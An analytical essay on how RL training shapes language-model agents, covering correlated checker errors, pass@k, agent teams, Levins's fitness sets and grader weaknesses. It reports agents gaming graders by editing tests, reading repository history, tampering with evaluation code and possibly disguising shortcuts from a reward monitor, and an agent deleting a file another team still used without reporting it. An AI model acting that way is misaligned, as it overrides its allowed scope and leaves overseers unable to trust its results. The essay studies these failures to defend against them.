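Suppose two checkers each miss 20 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error only 4 percent of the time. If they fail on exactly the same cases, both miss it 20 percent of the time, and the second checker adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

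m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

For two checkers that each miss 20 percent, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

Copies of one model are far from independent. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models each judge ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference. Repeated judgments by the same model had correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten of them provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Judges from separate training runs are somewhat more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed of their GRPO training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

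The table applies these correlations to checkers that miss 20 percent of errors. The last column assumes that one result in ten is wrong and that an uncaught error lowers the reward by 1.

| Pair of checkers | Correlation | Errors both miss | Reward the second checker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 4% | 0.016 |
| Different models | 0.24 | 8% | 0.012 |
| Same training, different seed | 0.36–0.39 | 10% | 0.010 |
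| One model asked twice | 0.50–0.93 | 12–19% | 0.001–0.008 |
| Identical misses | 1 | 20% | 0 |

These results are only illustrative because the correlations come from tasks with different error rates. A single checker would add 0.08, and even an independent second checker would add only a fifth as much. At the highest correlation, asking the same model again would add about a seventieth as much as the first checker, and training on mean reward would remove this second check if it carried a penalty of just 0.002.

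Models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more errors. In one extreme case, a Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. Together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, versus 71.8 percent for the best single model. People often disagree about how these sentences are related, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on a different task,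 the nine models were also equivalent to only about two independent judges.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing checkers from different model families helps. Their checkers were simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. With one type of classifier, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Accuracy can matter as much as independence. If two checkers each miss 20 percent of errors, the same drop in correlation reduces joint misses from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Lowering each checker's miss rate to 17 percent, with the correlation unchanged, would help about as much.

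Using models from different families helps more when one model checks another's work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models as solvers and checkers, and found that gains were largest when the two came from different families and smallest when a model checked itself. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in self-checking among six models answering questions about medical images. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if it had produced the answer itself. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the question again didn't fix this, because the model made the same or a compatible error 79 percent of the time.

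Extra checkers can also block good work. If two checkers each independently reject 10 percent of good results, together they reject 19 percent when both must approve. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied how many approvals to require, using votes from 28 models. Choosing the number based on which mistakes were more serious reduced their measure of loss from 60.3 under majority voting to 52.5. Also accounting for correlations between errors reduced it only to 50.8. A developer who adds a checker therefore also has to decide what happens when the checkers disagree.

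### How single-attempt rewards narrow the range of solutions

Varied approaches would make second attempts more useful, but training that rewards single attempts tends to reduce variety. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method in 40 percent of attempts and by a rarer one in 2 percent, and otherwise fails. Both methods earn the full reward, but ordinary softmax gradients are larger for more frequent behaviors, so the common method's log-weight rises twenty times as fast.

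At first, both methods become more common as failures become rarer. Once the model succeeds in about half of its attempts, the common method also starts to replace the rare one. By the time the model succeeds in 99 percent of attempts, the rare method's share of attempts has fallen from 2 percent to about 0.4 percent. This doesn't lower the training reward, but it matters on a similar problem that only the rare method can solve. If the model uses each method as often there as in training, the chance that a hundred attempts include the rare method falls from 87 percent to about a third.

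The loss of variety can be hard to see in test scores. Rath (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, found that correct solutions from GRPO were 15 percent less varied in wording than those from a comparison method, but neither method consistently solved more problems than the other when given 8 or 32 attempts. Different wording doesn't always mean a different approach, and easy problems may have several solutions that use the same idea.

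Developers can also tell each copy to use a different strategy. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried this in a mathematics competition, with instructions such as "start from small cases" or "work backwards". It didn't help. Changing the instructions moved the score by at most about 2 points, while switching from a weaker model to a stronger one raised it by 8.

### Success in one attempt and in many

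Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In 2025, Yue and colleagues used it to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models had overtaken them by 256 attempts, according to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026). Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and doesn't teach it to solve new problems.

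Other researchers disputed this interpretation. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) contrasts it with ProRL, another 2025 project, whose developers argued that longer training can let models solve some problems they previously could not. Critics also questioned whether pass@k was the right measure.

Yang found a simpler problem with many of the comparisons. Original models often write longer answers, so a length limit cuts off more of their answers, which are then marked wrong. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one original model hit the limit in 30.6 percent of its attempts, compared with 12.2 percent for the trained version, and the trained version stayed ahead throughout. At 32,000 tokens, the original model overtook it. Yang also found that most of the published crossovers were too small to distinguish from chance.

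With the longer limit and 1,060 new competition problems, the effect held for two small models but not for two larger ones. DeepScaleR, one of the small models, scored 7.6 percentage points higher than its original model with one attempt and 2.0 points lower with 128. The losses came from 2 to 3 percent of problems, on which training had made the model repeat one wrong answer. For example, the original small model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, it solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none.

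Training improved average performance on the hard problems, but the average hides losses that matter over many attempts. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training reduces the chance per attempt to 0.01 percent, the chance over 256 attempts falls to 2.5 percent. The model then also seems more reliable than it is, because its repeated attempts agree on the same wrong answer.

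Training can also add solutions. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning to write program specifications outperformed its starting version at every number of attempts up to 256, where it solved 96.3 percent of problems, compared with 85.7 percent for the starting version. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that training made some problems solvable that the original model had failed 256 times, but as the same training continued, the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of others.

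For software agents, the loss of variety seems modest. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) models the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts as proportional to k^(−b). Training with GRPO lowered b from 0.39 to 0.34, so doubling the number of attempts solves about 21 percent of the remaining tasks, down from 24 percent before training. Other ways of weighting the rollouts mostly avoided this decline.

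### Rewarding a set of attempts

A developer can train for pass@k directly by rewarding a set of attempts for its best member, as *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) does. This favors variety when the model doesn't know which approach will work. Suppose method A solves 60 percent of problems and method B solves the other 40 percent, but nothing in the problem shows which one it needs. With one attempt, always using A is best. With two attempts, the best policy uses A 60 percent of the time:

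| Policy | Success in one attempt | Success in two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% | 60% |
| A 60% of the time, B 40% | 52% | 76% |

The best mixture matches the odds, much as Cohen's plants germinate a fraction of their seeds roughly equal to the chance of a good year. This mixture also lowers the chance of success in a single attempt. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that an update for pass@k can likewise lower a language model's single-attempt success rate.

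Pass@k also changes which problems have the most influence on training. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the objective is 1 − (1 − q)^k, and its gradient is k(1 − q)^(k−1) times the gradient for a single attempt. With eight attempts, this factor is 5.6 for a problem the model solves 5 percent of the time, but only 0.06 for one it solves half the time. This weighting is sensible for finding difficult proofs, but it does little to make an agent more reliable at a task it fails half the time.

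When rewards are graded, counting only the best attempt makes training favor risk. Suppose a careful attempt always earns 0.7, while a reckless one has a 30 percent chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns −1. A reckless attempt averages −0.4, but the best of eight averages 0.88, so training on the best of eight favors recklessness. On average, 5.6 of those eight attempts would fail, and any lasting damage they did would remain.

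*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) makes risk appetite an adjustable setting and uses a moderate value to balance success in one attempt against success in many. TAP moves in the opposite direction by giving more weight to bad outcomes. A developer can't get both variety and caution by adjusting one such setting, but could reward the best result in a set of attempts and subtract the damage done by every attempt. The model could then explore widely in drafts it can discard, but would still lose reward for each reckless action outside the sandbox.

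### When more agents do less checking

Correlated errors limit what additional checkers can find. Adding agents can also lead each one to check less. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average bill below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

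The teams usually gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. A second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, had smaller gaps of 3 to 17 points, and Mythos Preview had the smallest.

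Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Programmers worked on their own parts and were less likely to test the whole program on real data. When they found a safety problem, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to someone else. Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system.

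The researchers also tried naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, and having the manager write a safety requirements document. The table shows the average change in the safety score, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary team. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases caught, and for news it is the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

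| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

Naming a lead worked well for sepsis but hardly changed the average for news, where combining a lead with the document was more reliable. Differences in testing, finding problems and trying to fix them statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap between single agents and teams on sepsis, but only 16 percent on news. The researchers observed these behaviors rather than assigning them, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that they caused the gap. Higher safety scores also came with a higher bill or fewer views, so the team's choices were not simply mistakes.

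The study didn't train any teams, but the break-even rule suggests that training identical agents together could produce a similar problem. Suppose n agents share a reward and each independently checks with probability s. A check helps only if nobody else has checked, so training reinforces more checking only while

pL(1 − s)^(n−1) > c

With the disk-cleaning agent's figures, an expected loss of 0.15 and a premium of 0.05, the best that identical agents can do without coordinating is:

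| Agents | Chance that each checks | Chance that nobody checks | Average reward lost to checks and accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.050 |
| 2 | 67% | 11% | 0.083 |
| 9 | 13% | 29% | 0.101 |

Each additional agent makes the others' checks less valuable, and the chance that nobody checks rises. If one agent always checks and the others know it, the loss stays at 0.050 for a team of any size. A developer could therefore train the agents for distinct roles and reward the designated checker for the errors it finds, instead of asking every agent to take responsibility for checking.

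### When training keeps the spare

If a success earns a reward of 1 and another attempt lowers the reward by 0.05, training on mean reward favors retrying after a failed test whenever the new attempt has more than a 5 percent chance of success. Making two attempts every time is harder to justify, because the agent takes the penalty even when it doesn't need the second attempt. If the agent succeeds 60 percent of the time on the first attempt, and the second succeeds in a tenth of the cases where the first fails, the second attempt adds at most 0.04, which is less than the penalty. If the attempts were independent and the agent could always choose the better one, the second would add 0.24.

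Scoring failed attempts in more detail might help preserve useful variety. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, had a coding model rank its own failed attempts by the quality of the debugging, so that the model could learn from groups in which every attempt failed. The share of tasks a 14-billion-parameter model solved at least once in three attempts rose from 45.0 to 46.6 percent, and agents were slightly more likely to test their code after editing it. Ranking only the successful attempts, partly by efficiency, lowered the share to 44.0 percent. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that rewarding efficiency can remove work that would be useful on another task.

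Backups follow the same rule, but training episodes have to include the moment when the agent needs one. Suppose a backup lowers the reward by 0.02, and one edit in twenty destroys data worth 0.5 in reward. The expected loss without a backup is 0.025, so training on mean reward should reinforce backups if the agent has time to restore the data before grading. If the episode ends immediately after the edit, or the training environment restores lost files automatically, the backup only lowers the reward. As with checks, group standardization can also discourage backups that are worthwhile on average.

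The choice of training accidents also affects where an agent keeps its backups. If accidents only damage single files, a copy in the same folder works as well as one on another machine and takes less effort, so training favors it. An agent with that habit would lose both the original and the backup if a faulty command deleted the whole folder. To teach the agent to store backups elsewhere, a developer has to include accidents that destroy the original and everything near it.

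## Generalists, specialists and shortcuts

An agent that keeps every backup beside the original is a specialist, like the plant that does well in wet years and badly in a drought. In the 1960s the ecologist Richard Levins worked out when natural selection favors specialists and when it favors generalists. His reasoning also applies to a model that trains on many tasks at once, and to shortcuts, which earn reward only where the grading or the task has a particular weakness.

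### Levins's account

Suppose a species lives in two environments, A and B. Each possible type of organism has a fitness in A and in B, so a biologist can plot it as a point on a graph. Levins called the collection of points the fitness set. Its outer edge represents the trade-off, because a type on the edge can improve in one environment only by getting worse in the other.

If the edge bulges outward, a specialist that gives up a little fitness in A gains a lot in B, and a type halfway between the two specialists is good at both. If the edge bows inward, the halfway type is poor at both.

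It also matters whether an organism meets both environments within its lifetime. If an animal moves between them many times, its overall success is the average of its success in each. If whole generations live in one environment or the other, success multiplies from generation to generation, so long-run success depends on the geometric mean, as it does for Cohen's seeds.

The table gives the results for two trade-offs when environments A and B are equally common. The outward curve is a² + b² = 1 and the inward curve is √a + √b = 1, where a is fitness in A and b is fitness in B.

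| Trade-off | Type | Fitness in A and B | Both met in one life | Met in different generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outward | Generalist | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Outward | Specialist in A | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Inward | Generalist | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Inward | Specialist in A | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Inward | Half specialists in A, half in B | 0.50, 0.50 on average | 0.50 | 0.50 |

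An outward trade-off favors the generalist, whether each animal meets both environments or the environments alternate between generations. An inward trade-off favors specialists in the first case and a mixture of specialists (diversified hedging) in the second.

How common each environment is also matters. If A makes up 90 percent of the total and the trade-off bulges outward, the best type for animals that meet both environments in one life is nearly a specialist, scoring 0.99 in A and 0.11 in B. If the environments alternate between generations, the best type scores 0.95 in A and 0.32 in B. A bad generation is harder to make up for than a bad spell within one life, so selection keeps more ability in the rare environment.

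### How algorithms combine tasks

For a language model, the environments become training tasks and fitness becomes p, the probability of solving a task. Davis and Recht (2025) showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that when each attempt is either right or wrong, common algorithms each maximize an average of h(p) over tasks. Here h is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm. The update for a task is then h′(p)∇p, so the slope h′(p) is the weight the algorithm gives to a small gain on that task.

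REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, uses the reward as the advantage. Its average update is ∇p, so h(p) is p and every task has a weight of 1. Subtracting the group's mean reward only multiplies the average update by a constant.

Rejection sampling discards the wrong attempts and trains on the right ones with equal weight. Averaging ∇ log π over only the right attempts gives ∇p/p, the gradient of log p, where p is the probability that the model solves the task. A small gain in p therefore has weight 1/p, which is largest on the tasks that the model rarely solves.

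GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives it the same weight that appeared for unpenalized checks, 1/√(p(1 − p)), with h(p) = 2 arcsin √p. The weight is lowest for tasks the model solves half the time and rises as p approaches 0 or 1.

These formulas assume many attempts per task. With M attempts, the weight in rejection sampling is (1 − (1 − p)^M)/p, which never exceeds M. The weight in GRPO never exceeds √(M − 1). For groups of eight, the difference is large:

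| Success rate p | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling, many attempts | Rejection sampling, eight | GRPO, many attempts | GRPO, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 20 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

Now compare a generalist that solves each of two tasks 65 percent of the time with a specialist that solves one 98 percent of the time and the other 30 percent:

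| Average over the two tasks of | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| p (REINFORCE) | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| log p (rejection sampling) | −0.43 | −0.61 |
| arcsin √p (GRPO) | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The generalist scores higher on the mean and the log. The specialist scores higher on the arcsine because GRPO gives so much weight to the last few points of success on the nearly mastered task. With groups of eight, the specialist still leads, but by only about a third as much. Davis and Recht note that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation yields something close to the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). On that scale, the specialist scores 1.52 and the generalist 0.62.

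At low success rates the arcsine favors generalists instead. A generalist with 35 percent on both tasks scores 0.63, while a specialist with 70 and 2 percent scores 0.57 despite a slightly higher mean success rate. GRPO therefore tends to spread ability across tasks the model mostly fails and to concentrate it among tasks the model mostly solves.

However, training moves in small steps from the current model rather than choosing between two finished ones. Suppose a model solves one task 70 percent of the time and another 60 percent, and can gain a point on either only by losing a point on the other. In large groups, GRPO gives the tasks weights of 2.18 and 2.04, so training shifts ability toward the stronger task. Rejection sampling's weights are 1.43 and 1.67, which shifts ability toward the weaker task, and REINFORCE favors neither. If the trade-off curve bulges outward strongly enough,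 all three methods favor the generalist.

Levins's theory also depends on the shape of the trade-off and the way success is averaged. REINFORCE uses the arithmetic mean of success across tasks, which corresponds to an animal meeting several environments in one lifetime. Rejection sampling uses the average log of success, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean, the measure for environments that alternate between generations. The formulas match for different reasons, though. In rejection sampling, success does not multiply across tasks as it does across generations, and the logarithm appears only because the method discards failures.

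### When the choice of h matters

Davis and Recht note, however, that a model that can master every task reaches the same optimum whatever h is, because it solves every task with certainty. They compare the dispute between GRPO and REINFORCE to a dispute between two standard loss functions for classifiers, and see no reason to prefer any h to p itself.

The caveat doesn't hold when the model can't master everything, which may happen because it is too small or training ends too soon. Two tasks may also look identical but require different actions, as when a hazard is hidden. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter coding model on 2,699 software tasks, using groups of eight attempts. On the third and last pass through the tasks, 48.6 percent of the groups in one run still contained both successes and failures, so that model was far from the point where h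 stops mattering.

It is less clear that tasks compete at all. *To Mix or To Merge* compares a model trained on five areas together with five specialists, each trained on one. The mixed model beat the relevant specialist on six of nine benchmarks, and its largest deficit was 2.3 percentage points, in programming. In Levins's terms, the trade-off either bulges outward or barely exists. But the comparison covers only abilities that the training rewarded, so it leaves out the mixed model's decline in judging its own reasoning.

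A flawed grader undermines the caveat in another way, because in the mathematics a "correct" answer is whatever the grader accepts. A model at the optimum could solve every task honestly, cheat wherever cheating works, or do anything in between, and h can't distinguish these outcomes.

### A shortcut as a specialist

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) lists skipping verification steps as one of the shortcuts an agent can take, along with inferring answers from nearby metadata and tampering with functions that affect the evaluation. Skipping a check is a shortcut wherever the grader can't detect the omission.

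Suppose a share w of training tasks have weak graders. A model that always takes the shortcut earns 1 on those tasks and 0 on the rest, so it averages w. Honest work succeeds with probability q on every task and bears a premium c for its extra steps. Under mean reward, training favors the shortcut when

w > q − c

If honest work succeeds 60 percent of the time and the premium is 0.05, more than 55 percent of the graders must be weak. Few developers would knowingly train on such a set of tasks. Harder tasks and a higher premium both lower the threshold.

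The way the algorithm combines tasks changes the threshold, but usually not by much. The table assumes right-or-wrong rewards with no separate premium, and gives the share of weak graders above which cheating everywhere beats honest work:

| Success rate of honest work | Mean reward | GRPO, large groups | GRPO, groups of eight | Rejection sampling, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 37% | 32% | 56% |
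| 65% | 65% | 60% | 63% | 84% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 94% | 98% |

Rejection sampling gives the most protection because a model that always cheats fails completely on the well-graded tasks, and the logarithm counts complete failure heavily. With groups of eight, GRPO is close to the plain mean.

Everything changes if the model can recognize weak graders. It can then cheat on those tasks and work honestly on the others, for an average of

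w + (1 − w)(q − c)

This exceeds q − c whenever q − c is less than 1, however small w is. Even one weak grader in a thousand gives the conditional cheat a slight advantage. The choice of h no longer helps either, because cheating never makes the model fail.

Models rarely recognize weak graders perfectly. Training then favors cheating on a task if the probability that its grader is weak, given what the model can see, exceeds q − c. If one grader in ten is weak and a cue is 90 percent accurate, a grader that shows the cue has a 50 percent chance of being weak, as with the folder names. That is below the 55 percent threshold for the average task. But the threshold is only 25 percent for a hard task where honest work succeeds 30 percent of the time, so such a model would cheat first on the tasks it finds hardest.

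Group standardization adds to this tendency. If seven honest attempts at a hard task fail and one shortcut passes, the shortcut gets an advantage of +2.65. On an easy task where every attempt passes, a shortcut gets an advantage of zero.

Agents cheat far more often after seeing another agent's cheat succeed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70 percent of those agents cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen only an empty record.

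An agent that learns which graders are weak would behave this way, but it should stop when a cheat fails. Vaid found that most agents also copied a cheat labeled as rejected, so some of the effect is probably imitation rather than a judgment about the grader. The experiments involved no training, so they show how readily current models use such cues but not how they learned to use them.

### How often models take shortcuts

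During the development of LEGO-RL, Du and colleagues recorded how often their agents used three shortcuts before they installed defenses:

| Shortcut | Incidence before defenses |
|---|---|
| Reading the repository's history, which can contain the fix | 4.6–20.5% |
| Editing the test files | 2.4–19.4% |
| Downloading the reference fix | 1.9% |

They also found that in about 2.5 percent of the tasks they inspected, the grader mistakenly applied the reference fix itself, so the reward did not depend on the agent's work.

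Alibaba's Qwen Team examined the same problem in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Even after the team removed later changes from the repositories' histories and disabled unneeded network access in a training environment, a coding model searched the history in 21 percent of attempts and tampered with the evaluation software in 8 percent. It retrieved an existing solution in only 4 percent, but those attempts passed 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for all attempts.

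The range across models is much wider. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In November 2026 the rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 percent, and that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest.

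Gray Swan uses a broad definition. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This was a failure of caution as much as a trick, so the comparison partly measures the insurance behaviors themselves.

Figures like these may be too low. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule, and uses a language model to search the records for such actions. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitoring model may miss some cases.

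### What might explain the differences

All the models in Gray Swan's comparison faced the same scenarios, so the test's graders and tasks can't explain why one model cheats 80 times as often as another. The cause must lie in the models or in how developers trained them. Three possible causes follow from the shortcut condition: how many training graders were weak, how hard the training tasks were, and how the algorithm combined them.

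The combining rule is the least likely explanation. With groups of eight, switching between GRPO and plain mean reward moves the threshold by about two percentage points, and the rule makes no difference to a model that can recognize weak graders. Google's three models also differ widely from one another, which is hard to attribute to the algorithm unless Google changed it between models, and outsiders can't check whether it did.

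Grader coverage has better support. The Qwen Team trained one version of its model with a monitor that searched each attempt for suspicious behavior, such as looking up the original fix, and reduced the reward when it found any. The table gives percentages of attempts, averaged over three benchmarks:

| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut flagged | 40.2 | 60.5 |
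| Passed, shortcut flagged | 28.6 | 0.6 |
| All passes | 68.8 | 61.1 |

Changing which shortcuts earned full reward therefore changed how often the model took them. A developer who looked only at the tests might not notice the problem, because the model that cheated scored almost eight points higher on them (last row).

However, the monitor that reduced the reward also measured the result, so part of the fall from 28.6 to 0.6 percent may come from the model learning to disguise its shortcuts. The team did use an agent to review new attempts after each stage of training, and added the shortcuts it found to the monitor. A reviewer with no part in the training would give a more reliable count.

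In the Qwen Team's records, attempts that searched the history passed 57 percent of the time, slightly below average, and attempts that tampered with the evaluation software passed only 41 percent of the time. Closing the leaks may have worked, and the habit may have remained because it had almost no downside. But agents may also turn to these shortcuts mainly when a task is going badly, in which case the low pass rates don't show that the shortcuts were useless.

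The mix of tasks could matter because some tasks are too hard for the model. When Du and colleagues had a model try each task in a large pool four times, it never solved 72.7 percent of them. Honest work on such a task gets no reward, so if a shortcut passes even once, training can reinforce only the shortcut. Du and colleagues kept only the tasks that the model solved one to three times out of four, which removes most of this danger if defenses against shortcuts are already in place. Without those defenses, the filter would also keep tasks that the model solved only by cheating.

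Nobody has yet varied grader coverage, difficulty and the combining rule separately and measured the shortcuts that result. To explain shortcuts in the leading commercial models, researchers would also need the developers to publish what they trained those models on.

### Closing graders and hiding tests

The most direct remedy is to reduce w. LEGO-RL hides the repository's history while the agent works, withholds the tests until grading, reverses any edits to them and blocks network access through a firewall that the agent can't change. Under these conditions, with no penalty for length, the share of attempts in which the agent reread a file after changing it rose from 73.6 to 98.1 percent during training. Good graders may have helped, but Du and colleagues didn't run a comparison with weak graders. Attempts also grew from 47 to 83 turns, which gave the agent more chances to take every kind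 of action.

Making a grader hard to cheat takes skilled work. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, built a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks and attacked their own graders before using them. One attack made an encryption function 194 times faster by storing its outputs and returning them whenever an input repeated, compared with 38 times faster for their legitimate reference solution. The grader now changes the inputs on every timed call. Another attack rewrote the file that held the reward. Engineers with at least five years of experience also reviewed each task in two rounds. A developer who trains on tens of thousands of tasks can't easily do all this for each one.

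Hidden tests that differ from the public ones make memorized answers useless. In the benchmark, some graders generate fresh inputs, and others alter the numbers in official tests so the agent hasn't seen the expected results. Hidden tests also make an agent's own checks more valuable. On a web-layout task, the public tests included 2 cases of one feature and the hidden tests included 22. One agent passed every public test, stopped, and failed. The more successful agents compared their work with an independent reference instead of relying on tests they had written themselves. The break-even rule predicts that training with such grading would teach this habit, but Zeng and colleagues didn't train any models, so their results don't test the prediction.

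Strict hidden tests can also backfire if they check details that the instructions never mention, because honest work then fails more often. When q falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the share of weak graders needed to make the shortcut worthwhile falls from 55 to 35 percent. This is a realistic danger. Zeng and colleagues cite an OpenAI review in which annotators flagged 61.1 percent of sampled tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark because their tests might reject valid solutions.

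A penalty for detected cheating works differently, because it makes the shortcut expensive where the grading is strong. If a failed shortcut loses D instead of earning 0, the probability that a grader is weak must exceed

(q − c + D) / (1 + D)

When q − c is 0.55, a penalty of 1 raises the threshold from 55 to 78 percent. But a model that recognizes weak graders with near certainty still cheats, so better graders are needed alongside penalties.

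### Training for the worst group of tasks

A developer can also use worst-group training, which divides the tasks into groups and maximizes the average reward of the worst-performing group instead of the average over all tasks. In the two-task example, the generalist scores 0.65 by this measure and the specialist 0.30. If the developer puts well-graded tasks in their own group, a model that always cheats scores zero on that group, so honest work scores higher by this measure no matter how many weak graders the other groups contain.

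The best-known evidence comes from image and text classifiers. In 2019 Shiori Sagawa and colleagues studied pictures in which waterbirds usually appeared over water and landbirds over land. Ordinary training produced classifiers that relied on the background, a shortcut that fails for a waterbird on land. Worst-group training alone did little for large networks, because they fitted every training example perfectly and so no group did badly on the training data. When the researchers also limited how closely the networks could fit the data, accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across three tasks. Davis and Recht's caveat therefore applies in this setting too.

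The method can fail to favor honest language models over ones that cheat. A model that cheats only where it recognizes a weak grader does as well as an honest one on the well-graded tasks. If those tasks are the worst group, the two models receive the same score.

The method can also sacrifice a lot of average performance for a small gain on the worst task. It ranks a model that scores 65 percent on both tasks above one that scores 98 and 64 percent, although the second model's average is 16 points higher. How often a hazard occurs doesn't affect the ranking. If the disk-cleaning agent's hazardous episodes form their own group, the method ranks listing the files first highest even if the hazard appears in one folder in a million, and would still do so if listing took away almost all the reward for the job.

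Broken tasks are the biggest practical problem with worst-group training. The group with the lowest success rate may be the one whose graders reject correct work, and training would then focus mostly on tasks that nobody can solve. In *The Verification Horizon*, tasks that a model never solved were much more likely than easy ones to have unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. Rejection sampling is less exposed to this problem because it makes no update when every attempt fails. Developers have to find and remove the broken tasks before training for the worst group.
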